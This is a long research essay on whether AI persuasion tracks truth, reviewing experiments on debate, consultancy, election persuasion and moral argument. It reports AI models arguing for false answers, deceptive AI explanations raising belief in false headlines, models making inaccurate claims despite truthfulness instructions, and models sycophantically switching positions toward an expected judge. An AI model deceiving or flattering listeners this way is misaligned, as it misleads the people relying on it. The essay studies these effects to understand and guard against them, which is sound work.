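With each question, quiz takers followed Claude's wrong answers about 1.6 percentage points less often, but there was no significant decline for its correct answers. After a quiz taker had remained at least 80% confident of the correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such difference with human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount the model after catching it out, rather than that people who know more are harder to persuade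 in general. A listener who can check some of a speaker's claims can therefore get some protection on the others. A single conversation about one conspiracy theory gives much less opportunity for this.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which deceptive AI explanations increased people's belief in false news headlines and reduced their belief in true ones. The explanations made people's ratings of the headlines 14 percentage points less accurate than they were with no feedback.

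Explanations can help much more when the speaker is trying to inform the listener. In *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch had people record their reasoning on 15 financial decisions and paid them according to how accurate their listeners were. Listeners who heard the reasoning as well as the speaker's choice became considerably more accurate overall, but none of these speakers had been assigned a wrong answer. True claims may have an advantage in everyday conversation largely because speakers argue for what they believe, and selecting arguments purely for persuasiveness would remove that source of advantage.

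### Whether listeners notice false claims

If listeners could tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, a persuader would have a reason to stay accurate even on questions with no agreed answer. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates, assigned at random, during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do, and the models relied mainly on facts and evidence.

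In all three countries, models arguing for candidates on the political right made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai's (2025) commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), attributes this to imbalances in what the models "know" and notes that it happened despite explicit instructions to be truthful. The inaccuracies in the models' claims do not establish that either side had a weaker case. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* sums up this study and the experiment on 707 political issues as showing that AI is equally persuasive when truthful and when lying.

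Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI models with several groups of people in conversations about ten British policy proposals. Relative to a chat about an unrelated topic, the models shifted opinions by about 14 points, champion debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary participants by 4.7. The debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them raised their effect to 9.7 points.

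The models' advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The test of the limited model does not isolate the effect of claims, because its messages were also shorter and slower, but the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words was.

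Liu and colleagues instead linked Claude's success in the quiz to emphatic words such as "completely" and "totally". In the policy conversations, the models used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for these words did not reduce the models' advantage. Emphasis may matter more in a short exchange about a trivia question, where there are few facts to offer.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the accuracy of the claims with an automated fact-checker, but the policy proposals themselves could not be marked true or false, so they could not compare true conclusions with false ones. Listeners mostly did not notice errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally associated with the feeling of having learned a lot, and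 about equally with persuasion. The number of accurate claims alone explained less of the variation between groups (75%) than the total number of claims did.

These are correlations, and an inaccurate claim may be a small error in a statistic that would have been almost as persuasive if correct. Still, they fit the conspiracy experiments. If listeners respond to the number of apparent facts, truth has an advantage only when the true side has more of them, and a model that can invent facts or select misleading ones will seldom run out. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Accuracy therefore depended on who built the model and how, and hardly at all on pressure from the audience.

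### After the conversation

These participants were mostly paid volunteers who agreed to read a stranger's arguments for several minutes, and in the voter study they knew the AI would try to persuade them. People who would never start such a conversation may react differently, and friends or doctors may persuade people in ways a stranger cannot.

The effects also fade. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The conspiracy experiments cannot show whether false beliefs fade sooner than true ones, because everyone who had heard an argument for a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving.

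In the correction, participants first read that the AI might have given them false information, then talked with a second model that had the whole transcript and rebutted the false claims in it. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation promoting the theory. In the fourth experiment, the same procedure left the effect of debunking intact among people who had heard a theory debunked. Persuasion toward false claims was thus easier to undo than persuasion toward true ones, at least when the correcting model had the full transcript of the first conversation.

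Less thorough corrections may not fully undo a false claim's effect on beliefs. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that false numerical information had little or no effect on beliefs in their experiments, but false stories had a substantial effect that persisted. A conspiracy theory is a story, so a bare retraction might work less well than the point-by-point rebuttal that Costello and colleagues used.

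Unlike those in the debates about hidden texts, listeners in these experiments had no opposing advocate or quotation checker, so they had to evaluate one persuader's claims as they arrived. The correction resembles a rival's reply, but it came last, nobody answered it, and the researchers had already warned participants about the first speaker. In a real dispute, an honest opponent would have to establish his own credibility while the other side accused him of lying.

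## What truth-tracking can mean when there is no answer key

The experiments on conspiracy theories and quiz questions could compare true claims with false ones because the correct answers were known. Nobody has an answer key for whether eating animals is wrong, or whether people today should accept slower growth to protect those born in 2200, and the reasons differ. A long-range policy will have consequences, but they come too late to help the people deciding, who also never see what the alternative would have led to. For moral questions, philosophers disagree about whether correct answers exist at all.

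People can sometimes do without an answer key, because one of them can show the others that an answer is right.

### Answers that one person can demonstrate to another

In the Wason selection task, a standard reasoning test, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, D, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7. Many people choose the 4 instead of the 7, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, whereas a vowel behind the 7 would. In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 70% to 80% of people solved the task when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% working alone.

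The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis had explained such gains in 1986 with the idea of *demonstrability*. An answer is demonstrable when the group agrees on a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, and has enough information to solve the problem within it. Members who are wrong must also know enough to recognize a correct solution, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to show it to them.

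A rival explanation is that people who are right are also more confident, and that others follow them because of that confidence. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. They gave 42 students three short problems with tempting wrong answers, then showed them a printed argument by an earlier participant, with no sign of how sure that person had been. Students who were wrong switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they read a correct argument. Students who were right switched in none of the 35 cases where they read an argument for the wrong answer.

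That comparison overstates the advantage of being right, because the students who were right had also understood the problem and the others had not. One later experiment avoids this. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that it cannot be determined. Of 50 people who gave that answer, 21 switched to yes after reading an argument for each side. The researchers then asked other people whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, which makes "cannot be determined" correct and the argument for yes invalid. Only one of 26 switched. Among people who started with the same answer and read the same two arguments, the argument for yes persuaded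 42% when it was valid and 4% when it was not.

In classroom groups of three to five, the share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63% after discussion. All 11 groups in which someone had the right answer before discussion adopted it. In five of those groups, a single member had to convince others who agreed with one another, and in four, the most confident member had started out wrong.

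Even in mathematics, a confident person can still lead others to a wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy problems. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. For perceptual and general-knowledge questions, where it is harder to demonstrate that an answer is right, weighting each member's opinion by confidence is enough to reproduce the outcome of a group discussion.

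In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) explain the success of groups by proposing that human reasoning evolved to produce and evaluate arguments meant to persuade. On this theory, people look for reasons that support what they already think, so someone who reasons alone or with like-minded friends tends to become more convinced of their starting view. When people who disagree argue, each looks for arguments for their own side, and the listeners have a reason to examine those arguments critically because they could be misled. Reasoning that evolved for persuasion would then lead groups towards the truth, provided listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones.

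Even in logic, groups do not always reason better than individuals. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso had Argentinian students judge whether syllogisms were valid. Groups did better than individuals overall, but not significantly better on the invalid syllogisms. In a later review, Moshman notes that groups are sometimes less rational than their members.

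Competition can replace discussion, but perhaps only when there is an answer key. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) had participants with conflicting interests take part in auctions based on the selection task. The participants learned as much as ordinary groups did. One of the two main causes was feedback from the payoffs, which nobody could calculate without knowing the solution.

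People in a moral dispute may not share the system of concepts that Laughlin and Ellis require. Two people who disagree about whether it is good to create additional happy people may agree on every relevant fact but not on what counts as a reason. In that case, neither will recognize the other's argument as a solution, however much time they have.

In ethics, arguments can prove little more than that a person's beliefs are inconsistent. Someone may believe that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is acceptable to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. A philosopher can prove that these beliefs conflict as rigorously as one can prove the answer to the selection task. But the proof does not show which belief to give up, and a persuader can attack whichever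 one the listener holds least firmly.

### How much a listener should trust her own conviction

When nobody can demonstrate the answer, a listener can still ask how much it means that an argument convinced her. Bayes' rule gives

odds after being convinced = odds before × *a* / *b*,

where *a* is the chance that the speaker convinces her when he is right and *b* is the chance when he is wrong. The fraction *a* / *b* is called the *likelihood ratio*. The table applies it to the consultant from the first worked example, for a listener who begins at 50%.

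| | *a* | *b* | Belief if convinced | Belief if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| After optimization | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |

Being convinced was already weak evidence that the speaker is right, and optimization cuts the increase in confidence it justifies from 7 points to 3. A failure to convince becomes stronger evidence that the speaker is wrong, but it happens in one case in ten instead of three in ten. A listener who starts at 50% and comes away feeling 90% sure is therefore 37 points too confident, even though the speaker has a truth advantage. In the puzzle about Paul and Linda, by contrast, conviction rates of 42% and 4% would justify moving from 50% to over 90%.

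Without an answer key, she does not know *a* and *b*, but she can count how often she ends up convinced. A high rate limits how often she can be right when convinced, just as a high approval rate limits a judge's accuracy. Suppose a speaker is right half the time and convinces her 90% of the time. Out of 100 arguments, 90 convince her and at most 50 of those have true conclusions, so being convinced justifies at most 56% confidence.

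In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes discovering how often he was convinced by wrong arguments. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too, as he did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This stopped only when he read other eccentric historians, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another. If a reader is convinced by five such theories and no two of them can both be true, he is wrong about at least four, and he can work this out without knowing any ancient history.

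Alexander concludes that if false arguments in some field sound as convincing to him as true ones, he should ignore how convincing they are and keep his previous belief. In the formula, *a* equals *b*, so the odds stay the same. He does this only for fields he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and there he accepts what the professors say.

This policy is harder to follow in ethics, where people disagree about who the experts are. Without experts, keeping one's previous belief mostly means keeping the morality one grew up with. Alexander thinks people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but he acknowledges that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. The first people to argue against slavery needed an audience willing to follow an argument to a conclusion that sounded strange.

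### Substitutes for an answer key

Alexander's comparison of incompatible theories suggests a test in which equally skilled advocates argue for and against the same claim before similar audiences. If each side convinces 70% of its listeners, being convinced is no evidence for or against the claim, and the experimenter can learn this without knowing whether the claim is true. If the side in favour convinces 80% and the side against convinces 60%, the audience is responding to some difference between the two cases. That difference may be truth or a prejudice that the listeners share. For example, an audience of slave-owners might well have found the arguments for slavery stronger. The test therefore measures the size of the gap between *a* and *b*, but not which of them is larger.

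Agreement between people who started on opposite sides is harder to attribute to prejudice, since their prejudices on the question differed, but they may still share other prejudices. Of the 215 people who first tried the puzzle about Paul and Linda, 166 independently gave the same wrong answer for the same reason. People can also agree because they all heard the same persuader. If the most persuasive argument supports a false conclusion, it will lead both sides to that conclusion, and stronger selection for persuasiveness will make their agreement more complete. A process that rewards agreement may also lead people to a statement vague enough for everyone to accept.

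Another test is whether a belief survives the best reply to it. Alexander's successive beliefs about Velikovsky failed this test. But a belief may survive because its holder is stubborn, and all the beliefs of someone who has given up on arguments will survive. In the same puzzle, all 19 people who had understood the problem kept their answer after reading an argument for the usual wrong one. Of the 166 who were wrong, 101 kept theirs after reading a correct proof. So 84% of the people whose answer survived the opposing argument were wrong. The test also depends on someone having found the best reply. If a long argument has a flaw that nobody can find, its conclusion survives every reply so far.

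The remaining substitute is to measure how well persuasion tracks truth on questions that have answers, and assume that the result carries over to questions that don't. That assumption is most plausible when listeners use the same cues in both settings. Judges in the debates about hidden stories relied heavily on quotations, which can't settle whether animals have rights. Advocates may also behave differently when they know that nobody can check their claims. Even one person's understanding carries over imperfectly between puzzles with almost the same structure. In Trouche and colleagues' study, 63% of students reached the right answer in their groups, but only 39% then solved two new versions on their own.

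It is also unclear which standards from science should carry over to moral questions, a problem Joe Carlsmith raises in his essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values*. A preference for simple theories makes sense in science if simple theories have tended to be accurate. Moral philosophers disagree about whether a simple moral theory is more likely to be right than a complicated one, and they have no record of past successes to consult.

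An argument could pass all four of these tests and still rest on a prejudice that nobody has thought to challenge. Whether its conclusion could then be false depends on what moral truth is.

### When deliberation is supposed to make a conclusion true

Moral realists hold that moral facts do not depend on what anyone would conclude about them, just as the age of the Earth does not. On this view, everybody could discuss a moral question under perfect conditions and agree on the wrong answer. Persuasion may track moral truth, but a realist needs a reason to think so, such as a human ability to recognize moral facts.

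Constructivists hold that a moral claim is true because a suitable procedure would lead people to accept it. One candidate is to revise your general principles and your judgments about particular cases in light of each other until they fit, a state the philosopher John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. Realists can also use this method to discover moral truth, but a constructivist who adopts it thinks there is no moral truth beyond what it yields. Jürgen Habermas offers another candidate. He argues that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a free discussion, where anyone may take part and question any claim, and where the only pressure on participants is the better argument.

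If a constructivist view like this is right, persuasion under good conditions partly constitutes moral truth. Asking whether it tracks the truth is then like asking whether a fair election tracks who won. But deception can corrupt a discussion, as bribery or miscounting can corrupt an election. Habermas distinguishes people who speak to reach an understanding from those who speak strategically, to bring about a result they have already chosen. An advocate rewarded for winning, whether a person or an AI model, speaks strategically. So constructivism does not justify optimizing arguments for persuasiveness. An optimized argument's success is at most evidence about what suitable deliberation would endorse. The likelihood ratio measures that evidence too, with "would be endorsed" in place of "true".

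It is hard to say which procedures are suitable. Carlsmith examines this problem for a related view, *idealizing subjectivism*, the view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some process of improvement, such as learning all the relevant facts. People who hold this view have to distinguish legitimate persuasion from brainwashing, and they cannot do so by checking which one leads to the truth, because the process is supposed to determine what the truth is.

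Carlsmith considers the suggestion that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, which uses the side-swapping test to decide what counts as fair persuasion. He finds that the test gives wrong results in both directions. People's attachment to whichever town they grew up in fails the test, but few would call it brainwashing. Some messages might pass the test yet overpower people precisely because of what they say.

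In one of his examples, a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Before reading it, she may see the novel as brainwashing, but afterwards she would see it as an insight. Asking her later whether she is glad she read it cannot show which view is right, because a process that changes what people value can also change what they think of the process. The same objection applies to any test that relies on how satisfied people are after being persuaded, and people who talked with sycophantic chatbots did rate them highly.

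### Results that depend on the path

Even if people eventually hear every argument, the order may affect what they conclude. Someone who first becomes convinced that only suffering matters may later dismiss an argument for preserving species, because a species cannot suffer. Someone who comes to value species first may treat suffering as one consideration among several. Both people have heard the same arguments, and neither has made a logical mistake. Ten arguments can be put in about 3.6 million orders, and an advocate could search these for one that leads people to the conclusion he wants. Fact-checking and rules against concealing evidence would not stop him, because he would be stating nothing false and leaving nothing out.

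Carlsmith treats this kind of path dependence as a serious possibility, not an established fact. Different paths might converge once people have learned and reflected enough. Even if the paths do not converge, people on all of them may reject some of the same options. He doubts that any plausible improved version of himself would want to devote the world's resources to eating bricks. Deliberation could then reliably rule out some futures without picking a best one.

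The question matters in practice for the *long reflection*, an idea associated with the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Once humanity was safe from immediate catastrophe, it would spend a long period working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. If realism is true, skilled persuasion during that period could produce a worldwide consensus on something false, and people would then act on it irreversibly. For a constructivist, the consensus would have authority only if it came from a suitable discussion, and manipulation would make the discussion unsuitable. If the result depends on the order in which people hear the arguments, and no order is better than any other, then there is no correct answer, and whoever sets the order would largely determine humanity's future.

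One might defer to such a process anyway because there seems to be nothing to lose. If all good procedures converge, following one reveals what is valuable, and if they do not, no outcome is better than another. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replies that this holds only for people whose values are still unsettled. Someone with firm convictions could give up something she cares about for a conclusion that would have been reversed if she had heard the arguments in a different order. Carlsmith thinks no improved version of a person has automatic authority over her, so she has to choose which deliberations to trust, and that choice partly creates her values.

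Crooked Timber's *Skepticism and human reason* (2023) is more hopeful about institutions, arguing that highly biased individuals can reason together in a relatively unbiased way if their institutions force them to debate and make it harder for them to cluster around shared misconceptions. It calls designing such institutions a challenging research problem. One such design for a long reflection could have several groups deliberate separately, with different advocates and the arguments in different orders, and then compare their conclusions. Disagreement would be a reason not to act irreversibly on any one group's conclusion. If the groups agreed, the order of the arguments probably didn't decide the result, unless all the groups had taken their arguments from the same few AI systems.

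## Experiments on contested claims and value questions

On some disputed factual questions, researchers can measure judges' accuracy by treating expert answers as correct, even though many people distrust the experts and the judges start out disagreeing. On moral questions, researchers can measure only which views people come to accept, and they need indirect evidence about whether those views are right.

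### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues compared debate with consultancy on 121 COVID-19 claims that experts had labelled true or false using journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. A general opinion about masks doesn't settle whether this is true, and someone who favours masks might wrongly reject it because it sounds like criticism of them.

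The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Each judge gave an answer, went through three rounds with the advocates, and answered again. The advocates were copies of GPT-4o, and the researchers instructed the consultant to put winning ahead of absolute honesty. They gave the advocates web sources for both sides, including misinformation that supported the false versions. Judges could ask questions but not read the sources.

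| Judge accuracy | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, before → after | 63.4% → 56.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Debate, before → after | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

The gains from debate reported in the abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are differences between accuracy after debate and accuracy after consultancy. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points over their first answers. The difference is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy. The 4.7-point difference among sceptics could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

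The rival debater helped mainstream judges mainly by keeping them from being talked out of right answers. They abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. With either protocol, they moved from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions.

The results also give an estimate of the consultant's truth advantage. Judges ended up agreeing with it in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong, much like the consultant in the first worked example before optimization. Some of these judges had agreed with it from the start. When it argued against the judge's first answer, it changed 75% of the wrong answers and 51% of the right ones. But it argued against more right answers than wrong ones, so it corrected 62 mistakes and caused 71. The quiz takers who talked with Claude showed the same pattern.

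Judges also became overconfident after consultancy, in which they heard one advocate. The researchers measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so judges would have scored better after consultancy by always saying 50%.

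The researchers did not assign judges to the two protocols at random, which seriously weakens the comparison. All 68 people did the consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more careful. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate, so they probably knew little more about COVID-19. But careful people may be harder to talk out of a correct answer, and debate's advantage was that judges were talked out of correct answers less often.

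Debate also helped much less here than in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where judges couldn't read the story being debated but could rely on verified quotations from it. On COVID-19, an advocate for a false claim could cite a real web page that supported it, and the judge had to decide which source to believe.

Among judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong first answer, 33.3% corrected it after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy. The difference is not significant, but it provides no evidence that an opposing advocate helps people correct firmly held mistakes.

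Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge debates using the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants. With these personas, it was right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not, compared with 69.8% without a persona. It is unclear why adopting a person's beliefs, including a sceptic's, should make a model more accurate. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the corresponding human judge 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one, so the personas did not make it a better imitation of the people. Its higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how biased people would judge.

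The researchers used only AI judges for the climate claims. Accuracy again fell sharply when a consultant argued for the wrong answer. Debate gave steadier results, although GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on whether the correct side spoke first. About 80% of the claims were true, so a judge who accepted every claim would have scored about 80%.

### Arguing for what a model believes

When a question has no answer key, researchers can still ask whether an advocate believes its own case. Carro, Mester and colleagues, whose group later compared human and AI judges, did this with moral dilemmas and questions of opinion in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025). In one dilemma, a scientist learns that the military will probably use her invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it.

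They asked four models for their positions on 300 such questions, repeating each question five times and then rewording it. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another, defending both positions on every question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

All four debaters had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own position. Carro and colleagues define lying as defending what one believes to be false, so they take this result as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

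A simpler explanation is that the judge favored answers it already agreed with. On a typical question, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same answer in 84.5% of the debates, whichever models were arguing. Many of the dilemmas are also one-sided, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go. If both debaters and the model judging them think taking the bribe is wrong, the debater told to defend it will usually lose, however well it argues, making sincerity look like an advantage. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role, but they did not measure them.

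A second comparison fits this explanation. GPT-5 was shown pairs of arguments that a single model had written for opposite answers to the same question. It tended to prefer the argument *against* that model's belief for relevance, clarity and use of evidence, even though such arguments lost more debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate stories, though they doubt that this carries over from people to AI. Unpopular positions may also need more defending, since a debater can reject a bribe in one sentence but needs a longer argument to justify one.

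Given these results, the choice of score would change which conclusions survive selection. Best-of-*N* with a scorer that rewards clarity and evidence would favour positions the models reject. Selection by the judge's verdict would favour positions the judge already holds, and neither score measures whether a position is correct.

Even a real advantage of sincerity would help the truth only if the models' beliefs were accurate. Suppose two debaters share a belief, and whichever of them defends it wins 70% of the time. If their shared beliefs are correct on a fraction *q* of questions, then

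win rate of the correct side = 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*).

The correct side wins 66% of debates when *q* is 90%, 50% when *q* is 50%, and 42% when *q* is 30%, which is worse than chance. Consistent answers to a reworded question are evidence that a model's opinion is stable, but a stable opinion can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text and similar human ratings may share the same mistakes.

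Carro and colleagues let the models choose a side and described the judge as someone likely to disagree with them. For example, they told a model that opposed vigilante justice that the judge was a vengeful man. The models frequently abandoned their own beliefs for the side they expected the judge to prefer, which they rarely did without such a description. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often without an opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often with one, so having an opponent did not reliably reduce this kind of sycophancy.

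In a version where the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in all but one of the pairings. This is the warning sign Kovařík and Carey describe, and it is a reason to distrust some of the verdicts.

### An argument selected for its effect on donations

Philosophers have run something close to a best-of-*N* search on human readers. Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues had found that moving stories about children increased charitable donations, but their own philosophical arguments never did. He and the psychologist Fiery Cushman suspected they might just be bad at writing persuasive arguments, so they offered a $1,000 prize for one that worked. *A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate to Charity* (Schwitzgebel 2020) reports the result.

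They received about 100 entries and tested 20 of them on about 2,500 people. Each person read one argument, then decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to charity. Average donations ranged from $2.22 to $3.54, depending on the argument.

Most of that range was probably luck. The researchers' *F* statistic, which divides the variation among the averages by the variation that chance alone would produce, was 1.58. Chance accounts for about 1/1.58, or 63%, of the variation, so on average only 37% of an argument's lead is real. The best argument was 66 cents above the overall average, so its expected real lead was about 24 cents. The best-of-16 calculation involved the same shrinkage, but here the arguments' persuasiveness is uncertain as well as their truth.

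To deal with this problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a second round with new readers. They tested the top five arguments on about 335 people each and gave another 471 people a passage from a school physics book. Donations averaged $2.58 after the physics passage and between $3.32 and $3.98 after the arguments. All five arguments clearly led to larger donations than the physics passage, but the differences among them were too small to distinguish from chance.

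In the winning argument, Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer write that $25 can prevent a person from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection. They suggest that readers would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight, and conclude that a poor child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much as their own child's. When the organizers asked about the $25, Singer and Lindauer cited a study that put the cost of treatment at $7.14, with a 77% cure rate, and said they had rounded up to be cautious. The readers had no such exchange with them, and a made-up figure might have been equally persuasive.

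Readers' ratings of the arguments did not match their donations. Only the trachoma argument scored better than the physics passage on questions about how persuasive the text was and whether it had changed the reader's behaviour. The other four arguments also raised donations by at least 74 cents, but a developer who selected arguments by readers' ratings might have discarded them.

Schwitzgebel, Cushman and two colleagues later tested 90 of the submitted arguments on 8,982 people. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports that arguments worked better if they mentioned children, described the specific effects of a donation or stressed that a small sum could do a lot of good. The effect and cost of a donation are good reasons to give, if the figures are right. The fact that a donation helps children is a weaker reason, since adults also go blind and die of malaria.

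Answering counterarguments was one of the weaker predictors of donations. Mill thought that arguing for a position in any moral dispute consisted mostly of answering the case for the other side, but a writer who selected arguments by the donations they raised would have little reason to do this. These findings are correlational, because the researchers did not add or remove features from otherwise identical arguments.

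Someone who sees only donations also cannot tell which donors followed an argument's reasoning and which responded to a picture. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues tested a philosophical argument that compares distant children to a child drowning in a nearby pond, and adds that evolution may explain why we care more about people close to us. The argument raised donations, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of an established emotional appeal built around an image.

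The contest's organizers accepted only arguments for giving to charity, so no result could have counted against giving. One argument would have been the most effective whether or not people ought to donate. A second contest could test arguments for keeping the money, but even if those failed, the reason might be that readers found generosity more respectable.

### The order of the cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether trained philosophers respond to an argument's content regardless of its presentation. They changed the order in which people judged hypothetical cases about questions such as whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, and whether bad luck can make a person more blameworthy. Order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups.

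The order in which the philosophers saw the cases also affected the general principles they endorsed afterwards, so reflection may not correct a biased first impression. If the cases people happened to see first have shaped both their principles and their judgments, the two can reach reflective equilibrium without either being right.

A later paper, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), tested philosophers and other academics on two well-known problems. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one, either by switching the trolley to another track or by pushing a person in front of it. Half the participants saw the switching case first. The second problem describes the same choice between medical programmes in two ways, for example as saving 200 of 600 people or letting 400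 die. Order and wording affected the philosophers no less than the academics from other fields. Making the philosophers wait and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case did not reduce these effects.

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous, 2021) reports that other studies have since confirmed these findings. The effects remained when researchers accounted for how much participants reflected, how expert they considered themselves and whether they already knew the cases.

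Researchers can use these experiments to measure unreliability without knowing the right answer. Suppose 70% of people approve of an action when they see one case first and 50% approve when they see the other first. Then at least 20% of people would answer differently if the order were reversed. If the question has one correct answer, each of those people is wrong in one of the two orders.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied only a few deliberately difficult cases in single sessions. Their results make it more plausible that moral conclusions depend on the path people take to reach them, but they don't show that philosophers who spent years on a question would still disagree because they had started from different points.

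### Statements written to win a group's endorsement

An AI system can also look for a position that people on different sides will accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group privately write their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the winning statement. The members then write criticisms of it, which the system uses to produce a revised statement.

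Tessler and colleagues trained the system on participants' ratings, so it is another example of training for approval, in this case a whole group's. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterward. This is good evidence that the system can find wording people will endorse.

Higher endorsement is much weaker evidence that the wording is correct. The system isn't arguing for a fixed conclusion, as the prosecutors at the Old Bailey were, so it is under less pressure to invent evidence. But optimizing for endorsement favors leaving out anything that would reduce support. A group asked whether to lower the voting age might all endorse a statement that young people deserve a voice and that any change needs careful thought, even though it doesn't answer the question. Higher endorsement could therefore mean either that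 the members had resolved their disagreement or that the statement had left it out.

The name "Habermas Machine" also overstates the system's resemblance to Habermas's ideal, because the participants did not hold the free discussion he requires. They wrote to the machine and read its drafts, but nobody had to answer another member's objection. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. Such a statement can still keep the majority's conclusion when the majority is wrong.
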